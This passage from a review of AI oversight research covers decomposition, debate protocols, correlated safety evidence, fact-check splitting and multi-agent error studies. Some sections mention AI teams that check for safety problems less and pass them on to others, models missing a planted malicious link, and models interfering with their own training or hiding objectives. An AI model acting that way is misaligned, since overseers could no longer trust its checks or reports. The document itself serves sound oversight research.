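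The most important test for oversight is whether subtasks help people on questions the model gets wrong. The model alone was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions. On those questions, 19.3% of individual answers were correct when people worked unaided, compared with 20.5% when they had subtasks. On the questions the model got right, accuracy was 43.5% unaided and 35.8% with subtasks. Both differences could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the subtasks helped people correct the model's mistakes.

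Another form of help in the same study was showing people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised individual accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model got right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by telling people what to look for in a long story.

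The researchers suggest two ways to avoid the failure on deception. One is to instruct the model to write subtasks about the AI's behaviour, such as whether its actions in each part of a conversation fit its stated goal. The other is to show people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, so they can read it in small sections without losing the context.

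## Whether checking each part is enough to check the whole

Step-by-step supervision assumes that if every step passes its check, the overseer can trust the answer. Ought's film-review experiment gave reason for caution, because judges accepted some false claims without noticing that the argument left part of the claim unsupported. The assumption can also fail with careful judges, because a long argument may have more steps than they can check, and an answer can be wrong even when each part is correct.

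### Checking a sample of the steps

Suppose an argument has n steps, one of which contains a fatal flaw, and an overseer checks k steps at random. If the overseer always recognises the flaw on seeing it, then

P(finding the flaw) = k/n.

If a 1,000-step argument has one flawed step, checking 10 steps at random gives a 1% chance of finding it, and checking 100 gives a 10% chance. A 95% chance requires checking 950 steps. Finding no flaw in a sample is also weak evidence that the argument is sound. An overseer who starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to have one flaw or none should still see a 47% chance of a flaw after 100 clean checks.

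Sampling works much better when many steps are flawed. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 29 random checks would find at least one of them 95% of the time. How useful sampling is therefore depends on how many steps have to be wrong before the conclusion is wrong.

In a conjunctive argument, such as a mathematical proof, the conclusion depends on every step, so one error is enough to break the argument. An argument with redundant support can survive some errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 600 of 900 studies find that it works. At least 150 of those 600 would have to be faulty for the majority to disappear, even if every faulty study should have found the opposite. If that many were faulty, checking ten of the 600 at random would find at least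 one faulty study about 95% of the time.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

Random checks are unnecessary if somebody can point to the flaw. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. One system might write a large change to a program while the other looks for mistakes in it. They argue about one function, then one line of it, and finally which version of a software library the program uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

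In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that some large arguments contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Similarly, in arithmetic, a fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors, and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them.

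To the judge, a flawed argument of this kind looks almost the same as a sound one, because nearly every step in it is right. An honest critic can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a problem, so the argument must either be small enough for those checks to work or be robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

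Sound arguments in Barnes and Christiano's experiments could be long and fragile too. Two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written. To favour the honest side, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Experts can also be right to believe something for reasons, such as long experience, that they cannot break into a short series of steps for a layperson to check.

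*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a safer form of debate that takes more work. One system writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The second system can redo the steps to find a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. According to the paper, a model may answer quickly using patterns from an enormous amount of training data, while the same answer in human-sized steps could be far too long to write. A recursive debate saves work by expanding only the steps in dispute, but it loses this advantage if neither system knows which step is wrong, because the second system then has to check them all.

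### A debate in which nobody has to find the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic no longer has to locate the mistake. One system, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities. Each round works as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. These figures imply a probability for the current claim, which should match the estimator's earlier figure for it.
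3. The prover scores points if it correctly predicted whether the earlier figure was too high or too low, and loses points if it predicted the wrong direction.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new figures.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give a 100% chance that one of them is false. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for the subclaim it picks, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. The prover therefore gains nothing on average by hiding a flaw from both systems.

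The main theorem compares the average scores of honest and dishonest provers. With d rounds, and a number ρ that measures how sensitive the argument is to errors,

honest prover's score ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

any prover's score ≤ P(prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The first line assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. In the second, the estimator can make η arbitrarily small by using more computation. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore scores lower than an honest one, and training that finds the best strategies should produce a prover that is almost always right. The guarantee is about incentives over many debates, so any single debate can still give a misleading result.

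The first line also needs the argument to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. In the drug example, reversing a random quarter of the 600 favourable studies always removes the majority, so an ε of one quarter makes the conclusion certain to be wrong, and ρ is 4. For a conjunction of q true steps, ρ is q, because the steps' error rates can add up. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three new co-authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

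The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d. Splitting a claim into ten parts three times over (d = 3) produces 1,000 steps at the bottom. If ρ is 4, a useful signal takes on the order of 64 debates. If the argument is a pure conjunction, ρ is 10 and it takes on the order of 1,000, which is no better than checking steps at random. The proof also works only for splits into a few parts, because its bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

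If the prover knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol rejects the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They suggest that a proof-checking program could check mathematical subclaims, which are rarely stable.

### How much of the problem is left

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave a plainer account of the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which led to a discussion with Beth Barnes in the comments. Barnes was impressed by the theory but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether unlocatable flaws are a problem for decomposition. The original difficulty was telling sound arguments from flawed ones that look the same. A protocol that rejects both avoids being fooled, but Barnes pointed out that it does not solve the examples from 2020. Barnes also objected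 that the stability condition ruled out proofs and any other argument where errors accumulate. The corrected definition is less strict and admits such arguments, but doing so has the drawback worked out above.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why this was not a substantial advance, since many people may not have known that a protocol could stop flawed arguments from winning. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the protocol, agreed with Barnes's assessment and hoped for more experiments with people. He also said that the two systems need similar knowledge and abilities, because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator has no defence against.

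The disagreement is largely about how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They left open whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces are independent.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with this protocol. Two copies of a small Llama model debated questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed during training, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Llama versions with three and eight billion parameters did not learn reliably either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to each other, and the estimator assigned nearly every claim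 a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, not only the models' size. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because every model they trained was small and struggled with the basic task of splitting a claim sensibly. They also did not measure hidden flaws, and they say the results do not refute the protocol.

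### Correct findings with a shared uncertainty

An overseer can check every finding, discover no mistakes, and still become too confident about what the findings mean together. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, writing in May 2026, consider this a serious risk if AI systems take over safety research. The research would have to combine many uncertain findings into an estimate of the probability that the next model is pursuing a hidden objective.

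Two pieces of evidence are enough to show the problem. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50% chance that a model is unsafe. Each of two tests passes a safe model 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and the model passes both. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | two passes) = P(two passes | unsafe) / [P(two passes | unsafe) + P(two passes | safe)].

If the tests err independently, the probability of danger after two passes is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or 5.9%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%, the same as after one test. An overseer who wrongly assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than three. After ten passes, the probability would be about one in a million under independence and still 20% under full dependence.

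Checking the tests one at a time cannot show which case applies, because in both cases each test is valid, its report is accurate, and its error rate is 20%. Even partial dependence matters. If half the time the second test just repeats the first, and otherwise it is independent, the answer is 14%, much closer to the figure for one test than for two independent ones.

Bowkis and colleagues expect findings to depend on each other for several reasons. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, human reviewers share biases, and research projects reuse each other's methods and assumptions. Comparing findings in pairs may not reveal this dependence. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but any two also determine the third. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model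 learned to interfere with its own training, every finding that relied on this being impossible would become unreliable at once.

Shared errors weaken the case for redundant support. Six hundred favourable drug studies provide little protection if they all used the same faulty measuring instrument, just as voting does little when the voters make the same mistakes. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can express that two subclaims are likely to fail together, but this does not remove the difficulty, because the method's theorem assumes that correct answers to the subclaims settle the main claim. That assumption can fail in a safety assessment, where every finding can be correct and the conclusion still uncertain.

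Using fewer findings would make the dependence easier to work out, but then the overseer has to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI system could instead condense a body of research into a few new pieces of work. Developers would score these by how well a second system could predict the original conclusions from them. They also propose testing models on forecasting sets of related events, where the right way to combine the parts eventually becomes known.

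### Splitting a text into claims to check its facts

Researchers can use automated fact-checking to test directly how well results from separate parts combine, by comparing a verdict on a whole text with one built from verdicts on its parts. A typical system splits a text into short claims, searches for evidence about each, has a model check each claim against the evidence, and combines the results.

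*CREDENCE* (2026) describes the case in which splitting should help. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of a sentence and contradicts the third, a model that judges the whole sentence may let the support outweigh the contradiction. The contradiction is much easier to see when the third part is judged alone, but the rule for combining the verdicts must then preserve it. A majority vote would accept the sentence two to one, so the rule in *CREDENCE* rejects a text if any part of it is refuted.

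As with Ought's argument trees, a single false alarm is enough for a strict rule of this kind to reject the whole. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, used a softer rule. They scored each claim from 0 to 1, took the harmonic mean (an average that low scores pull down sharply), and accepted texts that scored above 0.5. Under this rule, the result depends heavily on the text's length. If one false claim scores 0.05 and all the others score 0.95, a text with ten claims gets 0.34 and fails, but a text with 30 claims gets 0.59 and passes.

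Hu and colleagues tested three published splitting methods, VeriScore, WiCE and FactScore, with several checking models. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on supported texts and accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50.

| Texts | Checking model | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
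| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting lowered MiniCheck's accuracy on short Wikipedia claims by three to nine points, but two of the three methods slightly raised it on the longer ChatGPT answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and long texts, and to harm strong checkers and short texts. They explain this as a trade-off in which shorter claims are easier to judge, but each extra claim adds another chance of a bad split or a misleading search result. In simplified form,

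accuracy = (accuracy without such errors) × (1 − chance of such an error).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an error is 5% for a whole text and 15% after splitting. If a weak checker is right 70% of the time on whole texts and 85% on parts, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3%. If a strong checker is right 90% of the time on whole texts and 93% on parts, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 85.5% to 79.1%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately, so the formula fits the pattern but cannot yet be used to predict when splitting will help.

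Their best evidence comes from 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, which they split into a chosen number of claims. For single sentences, the F-score was 94 without splitting and fell to 85 with nine claims. For texts of five sentences, it rose from 75 without splitting to 86 with three or four claims, then fell to 79 with nine. The number of claims that gave the highest F-score was never higher than the number of sentences.

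Hu and colleagues also looked at texts that the system had judged correctly as a whole and incorrectly after splitting, and found four types of splitting error:

- **Missing context.** The split drops a key detail, or a link such as a cause or a contrast.
- **Ambiguity.** A claim contains "his" or "this event" with nothing to show what it refers to.
- **Splitting too far.** Simple facts turn into many redundant fragments.
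- **Changed meaning.** A claim adds to the original or contradicts it.

FactScore, which is designed to extract the smallest possible facts, split text too finely much more often than VeriScore. From a passage about a Russian fighter aircraft, it produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which can't be checked on its own. VeriScore, which is designed to keep only checkable claims, lost context more often. From the same passage, it left out the sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

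When a model reviewed the splits for these errors and revised them, the accuracy of FactScore with GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9 to 67.0 on the ChatGPT answers. Bad splitting had therefore caused most of the loss there. But accuracy with the revised splits was still less than two points higher than without splitting.

Other studies also report uneven results. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checking model, found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made a system worse at checking claims about numbers, mainly because some subquestions drew the model away from the central point. GPT-5-mini had missed a tutor's malicious link in much the same way when its subtasks were about gardening. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim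 Verification* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which the system didn't split a claim that had several parts and accepted it on evidence for only some of them.

Splitting errors do not always matter. *VetScore* (2026), a study of long answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 splits, most of them minor. Correcting the problems by hand changed the affected scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120.

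Even a good split needs suitable evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied 399 complex rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news. People judged every subclaim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported their verdict. A language model then decided whether each resolved rumour was true or false. Its F-score was 56.4 without splitting. When the model was given the correct verdicts on the subclaims, its score rose to 62.7 if each subclaim came with its own evidence. If all the evidence was repeated after every subclaim, the score rose only to 58.7, a gain that could be due to chance.

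The model scored 62.7, often getting the whole claim wrong even though it had a correct verdict and the right evidence for every part. People had marked many subclaims as unverified, which may explain some of these errors. The study used a single model to combine the verdicts, and simple fixed rules might have done better or worse.

In practice, a model gives the verdicts on subclaims, and some are wrong. Using such verdicts, Akhter and colleagues got scores of 58 to 60 with matched evidence and about 44 with repeated evidence, though on a smaller set of rumours. On a large collection of claims from many fields, splitting the claims with repeated evidence and no verdicts lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8. Repeated evidence is the more realistic condition, since matching sentences to subclaims took people a lot of work.

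The kind of mistake mattered as well as the number. One of the two models that judged subclaims was much less accurate than the other, but it answered "unverified" 35% of the time, compared with 16% for the better model. With matched evidence, the final scores were nearly the same. Akhter and colleagues infer that expressing uncertainty does less harm than a wrong verdict, although the less accurate model's results varied widely between runs and it identified only 4% of the false subclaims, compared with 31% for the better model. They leave for future work whether verdicts on subclaims help journalists find the disputed part of a story or just give them more to read.

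## Tests and records of AI agents working in stages and teams

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, and reads the result before choosing its next action. Developers now divide whole jobs among several agents, giving each one stage or one share of the work. Such jobs rarely come with an answer key for every step, so researchers have either planted an error and tracked what happened to it, or gone back through finished work to find where it went wrong.

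### Planting an error near the start

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out chains of arithmetic with three to seven stages, each using the number from the stage before. They planted one error near the start of each chain and counted how many later stages ended up wrong across 750 runs.

The test used five kinds of fault: a failed tool, an instruction that left the operation unclear, false information in the context, a conflict between two earlier outputs, and a stage that acted too early. The table gives the average number of later stages that each kind of fault corrupted.

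| Fault | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | 6 stages | 7 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear instruction | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| False information, conflicting outputs or acting too early | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The faults in the last row corrupted every later stage in every run. In a separate set of 150 runs, the final answer was always right after a tool failure, right 30% of the time after an unclear instruction, and never right after the other three faults.

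Recovery seems to have depended on whether the model could detect that something was wrong and still had what it needed to correct it. When a tool failed, the failure was obvious and the numbers were still available, so the model did the calculation itself. When an instruction was unclear, the model had to guess the operation, and sometimes guessed correctly. The other three faults produced a wrong number that looked like any other, and the next stage had nothing to compare it with. Automatic retries only delayed the discovery of these hidden faults, because the cause was still present at the next attempt.

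In a further test, the model received the correct value from the previous stage and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. With the same permission but without the correct value, it recovered from only 8%, about as few as with no repair step.

Chen and colleagues call these experiments probes of a mechanism, and that caution is warranted. A single model played all the parts, and because each stage used the previous number, some of the growth with depth came from the design of the experiment. The ranking of the faults is better supported than the exact rates. When the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan approval with four roles, recovery from tool failures fell to 70% and recovery from unclear instructions rose to 40%, while the other three faults still always ruined the result. Two other Claude models gave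 nearly the same ranking.

The paper also tests the router, the step that decides how to handle each task. A rule that relied on labels attached to the tasks was right in all 16 cases with accurate labels but in none of the ten with missing or misleading ones. A simple program that matched words in the task descriptions got all ten right, as did Claude. For those ten, access to the original description mattered more than how capable the router was.

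Dividing the work can also help an overseer without making the answer more accurate. On 20 short calculations, each with three operations, Claude was always right whether it worked in one go or in planned steps. It reported every intermediate result when it worked in planned steps, but only 37% of them when it worked in one go. If one of those one-go answers had been wrong, an overseer would often have had no step to inspect.

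### Tracing errors in finished work

When researchers haven't planted an error themselves, they need a rule for deciding which wrong answers were inherited from earlier mistakes. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a rule for long data-analysis jobs. Its test has 68 tasks with an average of 33 requests each. For example, a single agent might rank film markets by some score, change the score several requests later, try a different cutoff for one question only, and then return to an earlier version. On average, the oldest result that a request depends on is 11 requests back.

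Xu and colleagues treat a wrong answer as mainly a cascading error only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent made no new mistake in handling the current request.
2. The agent actually used a wrong result from an earlier request. An earlier mistake somewhere in the job is not enough.
3. Correcting that earlier result would probably have made the current answer right, or nearly right.

If the right earlier result existed but the agent picked a different one, this counts as a new mistake under the rule. The researchers had the coding agent Codex apply the rules to 3,207 wrong answers from five models. Cascading errors were the largest category specific to long jobs. Together with choosing the wrong version of a result and forgetting an earlier instruction, they made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly.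 Average accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a job.

People who labelled 200 of the errors without seeing Codex's labels chose the same label 81.5% of the time. The third condition is still a judgement about what would have happened, which an oracle test could check. The method also counts wrong answers rather than original mistakes, so one bad table that ten later requests rely on counts as ten cascading errors. A few early mistakes could account for a large share of the total, which would make early checks especially valuable.

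The agents had the original data throughout and could have rebuilt a bad table, but this protects later stages only if the agents go back to the data. They seem to have done so less as a job went on, since they took about four fewer steps per request by the end. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents increasingly relied on what they had already built and checked less.

To test this, the researchers erased the agent's working variables and tables once during each job, but left the conversation in place. Afterwards, accuracy rose slightly on jobs that had been going badly or moderately well, and fell substantially on jobs that had been going well. Erasing the work may have removed errors in some jobs and useful results in others. But the researchers grouped jobs by their original accuracy on the same requests they used to measure the change. An agent that did unusually badly on a job the first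 time would tend to do better on any second attempt, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

Inherited errors mattered much less in the pipeline described in *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to process reviews of scientific papers. The models divide each review into comments and sort the comments by topic. If a paper's authors disputed a comment, a model then decides who was right, using the summary written at the end of the review process. Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers.

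Weighted by the length of the text, the final decision was wrong 31.4% of the time when the topic was right and 47.5% of the time when the topic was wrong. However, 89% of the text had the right topics, so cases with a wrong topic accounted for only 15.7% of the text with wrong decisions. If every topic had been right, and the affected cases had then matched the others' error rate, the overall error rate would have fallen only from 33.2% to 31.4%. Even that may overstate the improvement, since a comment that is hard to classify may also be hard to judge.

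Most of the errors arose in the final decision, which was about 80% accurate for accepted papers but only 50% for rejected ones. When a summary was negative overall but did not discuss the disputed point, the students tended to side with the reviewer, and the pipeline often did not. The deciding model could read the comment and the authors' reply, so it still had the evidence when the topic was wrong. Better sorting would have improved this pipeline only slightly, even though a sorting mistake made a wrong decision 50% more likely.

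### Teams compared with single agents

Unlike those two studies, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the same jobs with and without the division of labour. Its latest version covers 260 configurations. The researchers tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave every design the same prompts, tools and total amount of reasoning.

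In the simplest design, a single agent did the whole task. In the second, several agents worked independently and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the third, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the fourth, the agents in a team debated with each other, and the fifth combined debate with coordination. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed under three of the five designs.

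| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Financial analysis splits naturally into parts that agents can do at the same time. One agent could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on the company's operations. The coordinator then combined their findings, and the team completed 81% more tasks than a single agent.

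In Minecraft, each action depends on the result of the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although finding the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory. All four team designs completed fewer tasks than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. With a fixed budget, every message about who should do what left less room for reasoning. Across all the tasks, single agents took about seven turns on average and teams with a coordinator took 28.

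Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced while working, how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more answers were wrong. Single agents failed 53% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have less than twice their failure rate. The researchers' factor for failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the error amplification factor did not significantly predict success on its own after they controlled for other features of the teams.

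On average, adding a coordinator only made up for the performance lost by dividing the work. Independent agents completed 37.0% of tasks, teams with a coordinator completed 46.3%, and single agents completed 46.6%. Coordinators were particularly good at preventing omissions, where an agent overlooks something already established. The omission rate was 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% with independent agents.

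The results also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain. This threshold is a tendency with exceptions, and the software and command-line results rest on just 20 tasks per configuration. The token budget was also small, averaging 4,800 per attempt, whereas people often use teams to apply far more computation to a job than one agent could in the time available.

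### When every agent could have checked

Adding agents can also weaken checking, because each one may leave it to the others. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues describe teams that achieve more than a single agent but behave less safely, even though every member has had safety training. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used software and consulting tasks to investigate why.

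They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. The term comes from social psychology, where experiments in the 1960s found that people are less likely to help in an emergency if they think others could. Agents in teams checked for problems less than single agents did, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on to someone else.

A team of agents can miss more problems than a single agent if each member checks less often. In an invented example, a single agent always checks the work and catches 80% of problems, so 20% get through. Each agent in a team of four is just as good at checking but does so only a quarter of the time, and so catches 20% of problems. If the four act independently, 0.8⁴ or 41% of problems get past all of them. The team would do better than the single agent only if each member checked more than about 41% of the time.

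Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise each other's work did not reliably solve the problem. Naming a particular agent as safety lead did help, as did having the coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Both make it clearer who has to do what, whereas a chat lets agents raise a problem without making any particular agent responsible for raising it. Srinivasan and colleagues note that Naumov and Tao, who studied a different form of diffusion of responsibility, had similarly concluded in 2025 that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it.

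These experiments tested whether agents deal with safety problems, not whether they get the answer right. They matter for supervised decomposition because an agent with a narrow subtask can treat anything outside it as someone else's responsibility. Adding more reviewers of the parts may not help if nobody is assigned to check how the parts fit together.

### Very long proofs with a program checking each step

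In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). The following month, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026), dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

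Both proofs are extremely long chains in which a single false step could ruin the conclusion. Errors did not build up as they do in an unchecked pipeline, because the agents wrote their proofs in a formal language and a proof checker tested every inference against fixed logical rules. The checker rejected any inference that did not follow, and no later step could count as proved until an agent had repaired the gap.

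If a checker catches every error, the finished work has none, however many steps it takes. Even if half of all attempts fail, the work needs only about twice as many attempts. Catching 99.99% of errors would not be enough for a proof of 100,000 steps. If half of all attempts were wrong, the earlier formula for a checked step gives about one wrong step in every 10,000 accepted, or around ten in the whole proof.

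A proof checker also avoids several problems that affect other teams. It does not miss errors for the same reasons the agents do. An agent that relies on an earlier result needs only its exact statement and can safely skip the proof. The checker also catches false steps without any agent having to take responsibility for finding them. If the agents divide the problem badly, they may waste days on a false or useless result, but they will be left with an obvious gap in the proof rather than a false theorem.

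The checker cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Suppose someone wrote instead that for any a, b and c there is some n above 2 for which the equation fails. This looks similar but is easy to prove, and the checker would accept a correct proof of it. Someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement to confirm that it is the intended one, and also confirm that the proof does not rest on unproved extra assumptions.

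This takes much less work than reading the whole proof. Only the final statement and the definitions it depends on have to mean what people intended. A badly worded intermediate result cannot make the final theorem false, as long as the theorem still follows. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is a single line about whole numbers. For the classification, the reader also has to check the formal definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one of those definitions accidentally covered too many groups, the checked theorem would claim less than the real one.

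Most work that people want to supervise has no such checker. A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that an experiment measured the right thing or that a set of tests is enough to call a model safe. The proof projects therefore provide strong evidence about long chains of steps when the checker is nearly perfect, but little evidence when the checker is a person.

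They also cannot show how much the teams contributed. That would take a matched run of a single agent with the same model, proof checker, human guidance and total computation. A single agent might have done equally well, or better, with fewer messages to write. It would probably have been slower, though. If 30 agents worked throughout the 11 days, one agent at the same speed would have needed about 11 months to do the same amount of work. Finishing sooner is a good reason to use a team, but it is a different advantage from making fewer mistakes.

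Ordinary records of agents at work have the same gap. A log may show that reviewers in a team caught 50 errors, but a single agent might never have made 40 of them. The log also cannot show how many errors the whole team missed unless someone later works out the right answers. Companies are also more likely to announce projects that succeed, so published successes do not give a failure rate for either teams or single agents.
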